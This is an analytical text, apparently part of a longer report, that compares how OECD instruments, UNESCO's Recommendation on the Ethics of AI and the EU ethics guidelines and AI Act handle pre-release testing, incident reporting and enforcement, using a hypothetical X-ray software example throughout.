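### Counting incidents from the news

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is a public database that draws its cases from news reports. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process, which runs daily:

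1. A commercial service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 news articles and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the events that involve AI.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, filters out events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the remainder into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article separately, and the most common label wins. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
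4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a summary and fills in details such as the type of harm and the country. It uses three articles from different outlets, chosen by how highly those outlets rank in their countries.
5. The software looks for the ten most similar events already in the database, and o3-mini decides whether the new one belongs with any of them.

About 1,000 events a day go in, and around ten incidents or hazards come out. (The same page also gives an average of 30 a day.)

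Relying on news reports takes few resources, covers the press worldwide and needs no cooperation from companies, but the monitor can't detect failures that journalists haven't reported. The OECD's *AI Incidents* acknowledges that many incidents never become public and that those reported in the media are probably a small subset.

The subset is not random, because journalists favour events with a date and a victim, especially if a well-known company is involved. If the X-ray software missed slightly more tumours on older scanners than a radiologist would, it could harm more people than a wrongful arrest, but the harm would have no single date and nobody may notice any individual case. The press is also more likely to write about failures that companies admit to, so a developer that discloses its incidents could end up with more entries than a competitor that hides them.

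Timing also distorts the record, because the monitor collects articles for four days after an event and the models write the summary when the event enters the database. If an inquiry finds six months later that the developer had known about the flaw, the software will probably treat that news as a separate event. The original entry will keep the first journalists' account, which the OECD doesn't verify. The cause of a failure and the testing that preceded it often emerge late, so the monitor is weakest on the information that would connect incidents to tests.

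The counts still show what the public hears about. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and health, and finds that the share of coverage is rising for some, falling for others and intermittent for the rest. A falling share may mean that a problem is shrinking, that editors have lost interest, or that another problem is getting more attention, so the figures do not measure how well companies follow principle 1.4.

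### A form that nobody has to file

Direct reports from hospitals, companies or victims could correct some of this, and the OECD has designed a form for them. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 candidate criteria from four existing tools: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal on product recalls, its incidents monitor, and the independent AI Incident Database. Each criterion is a piece of information about an event, such as the country or the type of harm.

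Two rules reduced the 88 criteria to 29. Ten qualified because they appeared in at least three of the four tools, and the other 19 because they added relevant information that those ten did not cover. The first rule is mechanical and anyone can check it, but the second, which produced about two-thirds of the form, depends on the judgement of the form's developers and the experts they consulted.

Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory, and the asterisks in the published list bear this out. They mark the title, the description, the AI system's connection to the event, information about the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. Everything else is optional, including several things that an investigator would want to know first:

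| What an investigator would ask | Status on the form |
|---|---|
| What happened, and what supports the account? | Mandatory |
| How was the AI system involved? | Mandatory |
| What kind of harm was it, and how severe? | Mandatory |
| Who is reporting? | Mandatory |
| When and where did it happen? | Optional |
| Which product and version was it? | Optional |
| Who developed or deployed it? | Optional |
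| What has anyone done about it? | Optional |
| How can someone reproduce the failure? | Optional |
| How was the system tested before release? | No field |

A valid report could therefore state that "an AI system" led to a wrongful arrest without naming the software, its maker, the country or the year. Another police force using the same software could not tell from the report that its own system was involved.

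Leaving the product name optional makes sense because Perset and colleagues want anyone to be able to report, and the man in jail may not know which program matched his face. Making the name mandatory would shut him out. But the form already records whether the reporter works for the developer, so it could require more from those who are certain to know the product's name. Perset and colleagues leave such changes to whoever adopts the form, noting that people who run other reporting systems may want to make more criteria mandatory.

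The lack of a testing field among the 29 criteria is harder to explain, because the OECD's classification scheme, one of the four sources, does cover how a system was evaluated. Reporters could mention earlier tests under "additional information", but few are likely to volunteer that they skipped one. Even a large collection of completed forms would therefore not show whether thoroughly tested systems fail less often.

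The form handles near misses well because its severity scale starts at "hazard", so the officer who notices the mole in time could report that too. It also distinguishes several kinds of AI involvement. Software that misses a tumour it should have found is a "failure to act", which counts as direct involvement. A doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion without checking is "overreliance", which counts as indirect. Reporters may tick both, and often should, because a developer filling in the form alone would have an obvious reason to tick only "overreliance".

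Anyone who files a report must complete the seven mandatory fields, but the framework does not require any person or company to file one. It contains no deadline, designated authority or penalty. It is meant as a basis for both voluntary and compulsory schemes, and a government that wanted a compulsory scheme would have to pass its own law.

Even voluntary filing has been slow to start. Perset and colleagues planned to test the form by opening the monitor to public submissions. In early December 2026, 21 months after their paper came out, the OECD's methodology page still described the submission process as under development.

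### Due diligence for companies

In February 2026 the OECD released its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which contains far more about testing and disclosure than the principles do. It connects the principles to the older OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which are voluntary for companies but which governments have committed to promote. "Due diligence" here means identifying and addressing the harm a business may do, in six steps: adopt policies, identify harms, prevent or reduce them, track the results, communicate, and help remedy any damage.

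The guidance covers companies that supply data, money or hardware for AI, those that develop and operate AI systems, and those that use them. Each step includes practical examples that "are not meant to represent an exhaustive check list". A company can therefore leave out any of the measures below and still claim to follow the guidance, provided it can defend the choice.

Where the risk justifies it, developers could red-team "the different phases of the AI system lifecycle". They should check that their measuring tools work, consider letting affected groups take part in or review tests, and support outside researchers who assess the system after release. Companies that use AI could run independent tests. For example, a hospital does external testing if it red-teams X-ray software before buying it and keeps control of the findings.

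Before release, a developer could write a response plan that sets out which scenarios would require it to correct or withdraw the system, what signs would trigger action, who sits on the response team and who may decide what. This turns the override clause, 1.4(b), into a procedure that the developer can rehearse. The OECD (2026) also recommends extensive testing before a suspended system returns to use, ideally with outsiders involved. It says the response team should include communications staff, but the elements it lists for the plan do not include notifying an authority, other customers or the people harmed.

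*Sharing incident information.* The later part on tracking recommends that companies document incidents and share information about them with affected communities, governments, workers, trade unions, civil society and academics. This supplies much of what the principles lack, and the list of recipients is about as broad as Montréal's. It also shares Montréal's weaknesses, because it sets no threshold or deadline and names no authority.

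Companies should publicly disclose the risks they have found and what they did about them, including details of evaluations and red-teaming. Where relevant, they should also disclose incidents and attempts to get around safeguards, particularly for general-purpose AI.

An endnote limits all of this considerably by exempting information that may endanger a company's competitive position, unless investors need it to make decisions and to avoid being misled. It has no similar exception for information that patients or customers need. Elsewhere, the guidance calls on companies to make good-faith efforts to communicate despite confidentiality, and to give timely information to people whose human rights they have helped to harm. Even so, a developer could cite the endnote to keep an embarrassing test result private, because disclosing almost any serious flaw would hurt its competitive position.

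Contracts may be the most promising route to enforcement. The OECD encourages companies to examine the AI developers they deal with and to write expectations into their agreements. A hospital buying X-ray software could require the developer to share its test records and report any serious failure within a week. A court could enforce those terms even though the OECD's guidance is voluntary. Customers need bargaining power to obtain such terms, however, and the OECD concedes that some general-purpose AI has so few developers, and they are so essential, that customers may be unable to leave them.

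### Complaints to National Contact Points

The Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises also have a complaints system, which is unusual for soft law. Each government that adheres to them has a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the guidelines and handles disputes about them. Any individual or organisation can bring a complaint, known as a "specific instance", in a country where the company operates or is based. The complaint can concern the company's conduct anywhere in the world.

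Suppose the X-ray developer knew that its software did badly on older scanners and didn't warn hospitals in other countries. A patients' group from one of those countries could complain to the contact point in the developer's home country. The contact point could offer mediation, in which the group might ask for a warning to all hospitals, new tests or compensation. At the end, the contact point would have to issue a final statement and could add recommendations.

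It could not fine the developer or force it to enter mediation or hand over its test records, because the procedure depends on consent. The main sanction is an official statement that investors, customers and journalists may read. The statement might matter a lot to a company that sells to public hospitals, but hardly at all to one with an essential product and no close rivals.

A complainant would also have to argue from the guidelines for multinationals, because contact points have no mandate to enforce the AI Principles. The OECD expects contact points to draw on the 2026 guidance when they consider alleged violations, so the patients' group could cite the guidance's passages on red-teaming and sharing incident information as a description of what a careful company does. The developer would reply that these are examples, not requirements. It is unclear whether any complaint about AI has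 reached a contact point, and the argument may well be untested.

OECD Watch, a civil society network that follows the guidelines for multinationals, spent two years lobbying for stronger guidance and was disappointed with the result. It mainly criticizes the guidance for failing to identify the wide range of harms that AI can do to human rights, workers and the environment. It also objects that the guidance doesn't address governments that use, and may abuse, AI, and that it mentions only indirectly the gaps other AI standards leave on consulting affected people and providing remedies.

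On testing, OECD Watch has the stronger argument. Someone designing a test needs to know which harms to look for, and a company that draws up its own list can leave off the ones it would rather not find. The OECD says it deliberately avoided tying the guidance to particular risks so that it would not go out of date. That concern has some merit, and the guidance does list high-risk *uses*, such as critical infrastructure, recruitment and law enforcement. But the OECD could have published a minimum list of harms and updated it.

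An online tool may make up for some of this. Australia's contact point (AusNCP) announced the tool, planned for mid-2026, in *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). It would help companies understand AI risks, and the OECD would update it as research became available. OECD Watch wants the OECD to concentrate its online examples on the leading risks and types of company. In the meantime, it advises campaigners to cite the guidance, despite its faults, in complaints.

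## UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

The 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in November 2021. Nearly all governments belong to UNESCO, whereas most do not belong to the OECD, whose earlier AI principles are much shorter. In one of its 141 numbered paragraphs, the *Recommendation* says developers should test certain systems before selling them, which the OECD's principles only imply, but it does not call for anyone to report incidents.

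### Unwanted harms and vulnerability to attack

The Recommendation groups safety with security, as the OECD does, but distinguishes safety risks ("unwanted harms") from security risks ("vulnerabilities to attack"). For example, X-ray software that misses tumours on an older scanner poses a safety risk. If an outsider could alter the scans before the software reads them, that is a security risk, even if nobody has tried.

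The word "unwanted" leaves out intended harms. A tester looking only for unwanted harms could pass a camera system that a government uses to track its opponents, because the government wants that harm. UNESCO covers this case under a separate principle, proportionality, which rules out using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance.

UNESCO's Recommendation says both kinds of risk should be "addressed, prevented and eliminated" throughout a system's life, whereas the OECD's text allows reasonable risks. Taken literally, UNESCO's standard is impossible to meet, since any software that reads X-rays will miss some tumours. Developers must therefore set the acceptable level of risk themselves, as they do under the OECD's text. The principle also doesn't specify who should address, prevent and eliminate the risks.

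The principle's only method for making AI safe and secure is to give developers access to good data for training and validation while protecting privacy. More scans from older machines would help the X-ray developer, but they would do little to stop attackers or to keep doctors checking the images themselves.

### Testing, monitoring, audit and redress

The detail comes later, in the paragraphs on policy, most of which begin "Member States should".

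| Paragraph | Subject | Operative words | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Audit, oversight and protection of whistle-blowers | Mechanisms "should be developed to ensure accountability" | Nobody named |
| 51 | Testing before release | "should be broadly tested by AI actors" | AI actors |
| 52 | Monitoring | "appropriate measures to monitor all phases" | States and businesses |
| 53 | Impact assessment | "include external review of AI systems" | Governments |
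| 55 | Redress | Harms "are investigated and redressed" | States |
| 56 | Certification | "re-certification if necessary" | States, which UNESCO only encourages |
| 64 | Standards | "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency" | States, international organisations and others |

Paragraph 51 specifies who should test and when, two of the questions that most principles leave open. AI actors should test before release, and "in real-world conditions if needed". On a fair reading, the X-ray developer would have to try its software in a working hospital. But UNESCO defines AI actors broadly enough to include the hospital and even the doctors, so the developer and its customers could each leave the testing to the other.

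UNESCO's testing requirement applies only to systems "identified as potential risks to human rights". This limit is sensible because it exempts systems such as spam filters, which the Montréal Declaration's clauses did not. However, nobody in particular is responsible for identifying the risk. Testing is part of an "ethical impact assessment", which is also where someone would normally discover that a system threatens human rights. A developer that never starts an assessment therefore doesn't identify the risk that would require it to test.

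Under paragraph 53, governments should set out a procedure for ethical impact assessments, "particularly for public authorities", that includes external review and opens the results to the public "where appropriate". External review is somewhat weaker than external testing, because the developer might still control what the reviewers see and publish.

"Broadly tested" is also hard to measure. In paragraph 64, the Recommendation calls for international standards that would let anyone judge a system objectively, which suggests that the drafters did not think adequate ones existed in 2021. Until such standards exist, developers can decide for themselves what counts as broad testing.

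The Recommendation sets stricter requirements for medical AI. States should regulate it so that it is "safe, effective, efficient, scientifically and medically proven", and, "where necessary", an ethics committee should review systems before clinical use. When a state buys AI for health care, policing or welfare, it should let oversight authorities monitor the system's effects.

Under the Recommendation's paragraph on markets, a developer based in a country with ethical standards for AI should respect those standards when it exports to a country that has none. Other charters mostly ignore this problem. For example, a developer that must test an X-ray system on several types of scanner at home should not sell a less tested version abroad.

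### Who hears about a failure

The Recommendation comes closest to a reporting duty in paragraph 55, under which states should ensure that harms are investigated and redressed. Authorities can't investigate harms they don't know about, so a government that took this seriously would need a channel for reports. UNESCO leaves each government to decide who would report, which failures they would report and by what deadline. The paragraph covers only harm that has occurred, so it doesn't apply when an AI system misses a tumour but a radiologist catches it in time.

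Stereotyping is the only type of failure that developers would have to disclose. Under paragraph 66, states should require AI actors to "disclose and combat any kind of stereotyping" in a system's outputs, but the paragraph does not specify who should receive the disclosure. It is rather odd that a developer would have to disclose that a chatbot assumes all nurses are women, but not that software misses tumours.

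Under the section on data policy, states should also set up feedback mechanisms "to learn from mistakes and share best practices among all AI actors". This provision is promising because near misses are mistakes and "all AI actors" includes other developers, an audience most documents leave out. But it appears in a discussion of training data quality, and a government could satisfy its wording by holding an annual workshop.

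The Recommendation offers patients a little more. People should know when AI has informed a decision that affects their safety or rights, and they should be able to ask for an explanation and have a member of staff review the decision. The patient with the missed tumour would therefore learn that software had read the scan, but nobody would have to tell them that it had read the scan wrongly. News of such errors would be more likely to come from whistle-blowers, whom paragraph 43 would protect, or from journalists, who under paragraph 115 should have the rights and resources to report on AI's harms.

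### What member states owe

UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), a working document for the experts who prepared the first draft, explains that a UNESCO recommendation sets out norms and invites states to apply them through laws or other steps. States do not ratify a recommendation as they would a treaty. Under the adopted text, states apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis", in keeping with their own constitutions.

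After adoption, UNESCO invites each state to report on the measures it has taken, "generally every four years", so the first reports were due around the end of 2025. The working document presents these reports as a way to find good practices, gaps and new risks. The Recommendation doesn't mention these reports. Its paragraphs on monitoring ask states to evaluate their policies "credibly and transparently" and say they "may wish to consider" bodies that might help, such as an ethics commission.

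Like the OECD's implementation reports, the reports on UNESCO's Recommendation cover government policy rather than the conduct of particular companies, and governments write them about themselves. A government that reports no progress, or sends no report, faces no penalty under the Recommendation.

UNESCO's leaders described the results in general terms in September 2026, at the agency's fourth global forum on AI ethics in Riyadh. Its head, Khaled El Enany, believed that countries were increasingly turning the principles into policies, strategies and institutions, according to Qatar News Agency's *UNESCO Chief Says AI Governance Requires Combined Global Efforts* (2026). His deputy, Asa Regner, was less optimistic, saying that "governance struggles to keep pace" with AI (Xinhua, *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh*, 2026). Both may be right, since a country can adopt a strategy every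 few years and still fall behind, but neither remark is evidence that safety testing has increased.

### A tool for countries and a tool for projects

UNESCO promised two tools in the Recommendation and has since published both. In a flyer, UNESCO justifies them by "the impossibility of codifying and regulating every single aspect of AI" without stifling innovation. But UNESCO also considers self-regulation, the norm until now, "insufficient", according to the foreword to its readiness method.

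The Readiness Assessment Methodology evaluates a country using indicators in five areas: law and regulation, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technology and infrastructure. According to UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology*, staff developed these indicators from the themes of the Recommendation, with guidance from a group of experts. An assessment can establish whether a country has relevant laws on testing and failures and an authority able to enforce them. It doesn't examine any AI system, so a country could look ready even if its hospitals used software that nobody had checked.

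Projects are the subject of UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), which public bodies can use when they buy AI. It has two parts:

1. *Scoping questions.* These cover what the project is, whether AI is a proportionate way to do it, who is responsible for what, and which outside groups take part.
2. *Questions on each UNESCO principle.* Safety and security come first, followed by fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight and others.

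The order is good because a hospital should ask whether it needs the software before asking how to make it safe. AI actors would also do the testing in paragraph 51 during the assessment, and external reviewers would join at that stage under paragraph 53. A completed assessment records what people expected to go wrong, which would be very useful to an investigator checking whether the hospital had foreseen trouble with older scanners. But an assessment finished before release can't include later failures, so the monitoring in paragraph 52 would have to record them.

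UNESCO has also tried to bring testing to people outside the industry. A playbook from UNESCO (2025) presents red-teaming as an accessible way to expose stereotypes and bias in generative AI. A women's group, for example, could use it to test a public chatbot and publish the findings without the developer's consent. The method suits chatbots better than X-ray software, which few outsiders can access.

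### Chile's assessment and those that followed

Chile was the first country to complete UNESCO's readiness assessment. UNESCO worked on it for a year with the government and a consultancy, Foresight, as part of a project that also covered Brazil, Senegal and Morocco. UNESCO's *Chile: Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* combines a diagnosis of the country with concerns raised in a 2023 national consultation, and ends with a roadmap. It describes Chile's 2021 national AI policy as substantive.

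The main recommendations, as indicelatam.cl, the site of a Latin American AI index, lists them, were for Chile to:

- give priority to laws on data protection and cybersecurity;
- create a specialised body to oversee its AI policy and suggest improvements to regulation;
- write AI strategies for municipalities;
- study AI's effects on culture and the environment;
- attract investment in infrastructure and retrain workers.

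None of these measures is about testing AI systems or reporting their failures. Under UNESCO's distinction, a cybersecurity law deals with vulnerability to attack, and a data protection law governs what happens to the patients' scans. Neither law would require anyone to check whether the software finds tumours. The proposed oversight body could address this, and might be the most valuable item on the list, but only if Chile gave it the power to demand test results.

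Later assessments focus on similar matters. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* attributes El Salvador's strong position in the region to its data protection and cybersecurity laws. The *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) states that Cambodia had no finished national AI strategy and was still working on a law on personal data. According to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026), India launched its assessment of governance, the workforce and infrastructure in February 2026 after consulting more than 600 people and organisations. These are reasonable priorities for a country still building its institutions, and a duty to report incidents is of little use without an authority to read the reports.

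UNESCO was working with more than 50 countries when Chile's report came out, and with nearly 60 by 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. These figures include countries that had not finished their assessments, so the number of completed assessments is lower.

UNESCO's online observatory, which collects country profiles, also displays global statistics on reported AI incidents, according to Malta's digital authority, the MDIA. A government can use these statistics to follow trends, but a hospital cannot use a worldwide total to identify which product failed.

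### How much near-universal adoption is worth

States apply the Recommendation voluntarily, so the ITU goes too far in describing it as committing all 194 of UNESCO's current members to its principles. The breadth of support still has some value. China and Russia belong to UNESCO but had not signed up to the OECD's principles in 2019. A government with no AI law could copy paragraph 51 without seeming to side with one bloc, and a patients' group in almost any country could quote it to the health ministry.

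Adoption required very little of governments. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) records that 102 member states took part in the negotiating sessions, just over half of those that later adopted the Recommendation. Some adopters were already at odds with it. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) points out that UNESCO's members include countries known to use AI for mass surveillance, which the text rejects. The sentence rejecting it is among the clearest in the Recommendation. If a state can adopt that sentence without changing its practices, it can also adopt the call for systems to be "broadly tested" without acting on it.

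The jurisdictions outside the EU that Schwab and colleagues surveyed also still lack binding duties to evaluate general-purpose models. Adoption of the Recommendation therefore seems to show mainly that governments found its wording acceptable. The Recommendation may have helped some of them write AI strategies, but there is little sign that it has made developers test their models.

The United States never adopted the Recommendation. It attended the 2021 negotiations as an observer because it was not then a UNESCO member. It rejoined about two years before the Trump administration announced in July 2025 that it would leave again (Michigan Public, 2025). In a statement that the campaign group Eagle Forum reprinted in *No to UNESCO*, the State Department objected to "divisive social and cultural causes" and to the admission of Palestine. The country remains a full member until the withdrawal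 takes effect on December 31, 2026. At the end of September 2026, the Chinese news site Huanqiu (环球网, 2026) still listed UNESCO among the bodies the United States had announced it would leave.

The United States' departure from UNESCO will not end any legal duties, because the Recommendation created none. Its guidance to AI actors will still cover OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But UNESCO will no longer ask the US government, which is best placed to demand tests and incident reports from those companies, to account for its progress as a member.

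## The EU ethics guidelines and the AI Act that followed

In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 52 members the European Commission had chosen, published its voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, which turned many of the same ideas into legal duties backed by fines. But as of December 2026 most of the testing duties had not taken effect, because the EU had postponed them in July, a few days before the first were due to apply.

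### What the expert group wanted

The guidelines contain seven requirements, two of which concern testing and failure. One is "technical robustness and safety", which has four parts:

- *Resilience to attack and security.* Developers protect the system's data, model and hardware from attackers, and consider how people might abuse it.
- *Fallback plan and general safety.* When something goes wrong, the system can switch to simpler rules, for example, or wait for a human operator.
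- *Accuracy.* The system makes correct judgements and, where errors are unavoidable, can indicate how likely they are.
- *Reliability and reproducibility.* The system works properly with a range of inputs and in a range of situations, and it behaves the same way when someone repeats a test under the same conditions.

Some of the guidelines are specific enough to check. For example, X-ray software that met the accuracy guideline would show how likely each reading was to be wrong, so a doctor would know which scans to recheck. The expert group also warned that traditional testing is not enough for AI, because some faults appear only with realistic data. It suggested that developers consider red teams and "bug bounties", which reward outsiders for finding and reporting flaws.

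The other requirement is accountability. Organisations should identify, document and minimise the potential negative impacts of their systems. This includes near misses, since the impacts need only be potential. Organisations should also be able to report on the decisions behind an outcome, and independent auditors should be able to examine safety-critical systems. The group also wanted protection for "whistle-blowers, NGOs, trade unions or other entities" that report legitimate concerns. But it didn't specify who should receive a report or by when, so a developer could satisfy much of the requirement with a careful internal log.

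### A questionnaire with no pass mark

In July 2020 the expert group published the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, after more than 350 participants had tried out or commented on a draft. It turned the seven requirements into questions that developers could answer on paper or online. The questions cover whether the developer has red-teamed the system, tested its fallback plans, and given suppliers, users and workers a way to report vulnerabilities.

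The questions improved on the principles because someone at the company has to answer yes or no to a question such as "Did you red-team the system?"

Still, the answers were not binding. Companies could choose not to complete the list, and those that completed it assessed themselves and did not send the results to any authority. A developer who answered "no" to every question about testing could still release the product immediately. The list was probably most useful to engineers who already wanted to test and needed something to show their managers.

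### How the requirements became duties

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on August 1, 2024. Its preamble refers to the 2019 guidelines and lists all seven requirements. It then explains all of them except accountability, the one that dealt with reporting.

| 2019 guidelines | AI Act |
|---|---|
| Preventive approach to risk, and testing | Article 9: risk management and testing |
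| Accuracy, reliability, fallback plans, resilience to attack | Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Identifying and minimising negative impacts in use | Article 72: monitoring after sale |
| Reporting negative impacts | Article 73: reports of serious incidents |
| Protection for those who raise concerns | Article 87: protection for whistle-blowers |
| Nothing specific to general-purpose models | Article 55: evaluation and incident reports for the most capable models |

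The duties in Articles 9, 15, 72 and 73 cover only "high-risk" systems and fall on "providers", roughly the companies that develop a system and sell it under their own name. A system can be high-risk because it has a use on a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, or because it is, or is part of, a product that already needs an outside safety assessment. The X-ray software would normally qualify as a medical device of this kind. A spam filter would not qualify on either ground, although the 2019 guidelines applied to it.

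The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires providers to test a high-risk system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". For example, a provider of X-ray software might require it to find 95% of tumours on every common type of scanner. Setting the figure first prevents the provider from lowering it after a poor result. But the provider chooses the figure, and normally also judges whether the remaining risk is "acceptable". Testing in real-world conditions is optional.

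Article 9 also covers foreseeable misuse, as the OECD's principles do. Providers must look for new risks in the data they gather after sale. If a system makes an error on an older scanner at one hospital, for example, the provider should change how it manages that risk and, ideally, how it tests the system.

*Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.* Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of each. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and guard against attacks such as tampering with the training data. Like the guidelines, the Act includes backup plans as one way to make a system robust. The guidelines also said that a system should indicate how likely it is to be wrong. The Act replaces this with a general accuracy figure, which is less useful to a doctor looking at one scan.

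Article 72 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so they can't simply wait for complaints. They can rely on data from the hospitals that use the software, but a hospital with no time to compare the software's readings with later diagnoses will have little to send.

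The AI Act does less to carry out the guidelines' call for independent audit. Providers of most systems on its list of sensitive uses may assess their own compliance. Medical devices and other products go through the assessment that product law already requires, and a high-risk classification does not by itself add an outside assessment.

### Reporting a serious incident

The Act uses the term "serious incident" for an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of the following:

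- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This resembles the OECD's definition of an AI incident but sets a higher threshold. If faulty software blacks out a city for two days, the disruption is serious but arguably not irreversible, so the provider might have to report it only if someone suffered serious harm. *AI Act Incident Notification* pointed out before the law was final that the threshold for "serious" is vaguer than the OECD's. Sidhu and colleagues also raise the problem of whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many.

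The procedure, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*, starts when the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident:

1. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator) in the country where the incident happened. It must do so as soon as it establishes that the system was, or was reasonably likely to be, the cause.
2. The latest date depends on the harm. It is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries. It is ten days for a death and 15 days for anything else. The first report may be incomplete.
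3. The provider investigates, assesses the risk and takes corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.
4. The authority takes appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. It also notifies the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted.

The rule about alterations is good because developers' first instinct will be to patch the software, which can destroy the evidence.

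When the developer of a general-purpose model also builds a high-risk system on it, the report usually goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law of July 2026 better known as the digital omnibus, introduced this rule. The AI Office must pass the information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, but it has no matching duty to inform the country where the harm occurred.

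The case of the patient with the missed tumour falls largely outside this procedure. Under Article 73, providers of medical devices that use AI have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because an older EU law on medical devices already requires them to report harm to health.

### Fines, and what the public learns

Providers that breach their main obligations for high-risk systems face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties*. For larger companies, the limit is whichever sum is higher.

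These fines clearly cover a provider that skips testing, but they cover a missed incident report less clearly. The listed obligations include having a procedure for reporting serious incidents but not Article 73, which requires the reports, so member states set the penalty for failing to send one. The omnibus closed this gap for systems under the AI Office, which can fine a provider for breaching any provision that applies to it. The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate.

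Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the reports or to tell the people harmed, so the public will learn little from them, though regulators may learn a lot. If an incident involves fundamental rights, the authority must inform the public bodies that protect those rights. Other hospitals have a better chance of hearing about an incident, because a provider that corrects or withdraws a non-compliant system must inform the organisations using it. Rival developers whose systems have the same flaw have no right to be told.

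When the AI Office decides that a company broke the rules, it must publish the decision, including the company's name and any penalty. A company that promptly reports an incident and fixes the fault may therefore never be named publicly, which gives it some reason to be honest. But researchers who want to know how often recruitment software fails will still have to rely largely on news reports.

### The most capable general-purpose models

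The 2019 guidelines were written mainly with task-specific systems in mind. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models to the AI Act, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods. This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" (red-teaming), as RGPD's *Article 55* shows. Providers must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has issued a form for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

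The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires outside evaluators and sets the number of days for reporting, which Article 55 does not do. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

*External evaluation.* Signatories promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model in addition to their own tests. A company may skip this if it can show that its model is as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. After release, signatories also give some outside evaluators free access to the model.

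The second exception could become a loophole, since the company judges who is suitable. But few organisations can test a frontier model for, say, its ability to help with biological weapons, and a rule without exceptions might have led companies to hire unqualified testers.

*Incident deadlines.* The Code has the same limits of two, ten and 15 days as Article 73, and adds a limit of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Signatories then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The Code also mentions including near-miss data in a report where it helps explain a serious incident, but a near miss alone does not require a report.

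In August 2025, the Commission's list of signatories to the Code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the promises above. Meta announced that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Providers that refuse to sign still have the duties in Article 55. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they can demonstrate compliance through "alternative adequate means". Meta must therefore evaluate any model with systemic risk and report serious incidents, but it can propose its own way of doing so.

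According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, "most of the relevant providers have signed" the Code and are carrying it out. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, order a company to reduce risks, impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover and have a model withdrawn. It prefers "technical compliance dialogues", in which the AI Office discusses a company's practices directly with the company. These talks may well be the quickest way to fix a weak test. But information the Commission obtains under Article 55 is confidential, according to *Article 55* on euaiact.com, so outsiders can't tell whether the talks have changed anything.

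### Which duties apply now

The omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the testing duties for listed high-risk uses were due to start. The position in December 2026 was as follows.

| Duty | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and incident reports for the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55) | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Testing, accuracy and security of systems on the list of sensitive uses (Articles 9 and 15) | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
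| The same duties for medical devices and other regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Monitoring and serious-incident reports for high-risk systems (Articles 72 and 73) | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged on paper |

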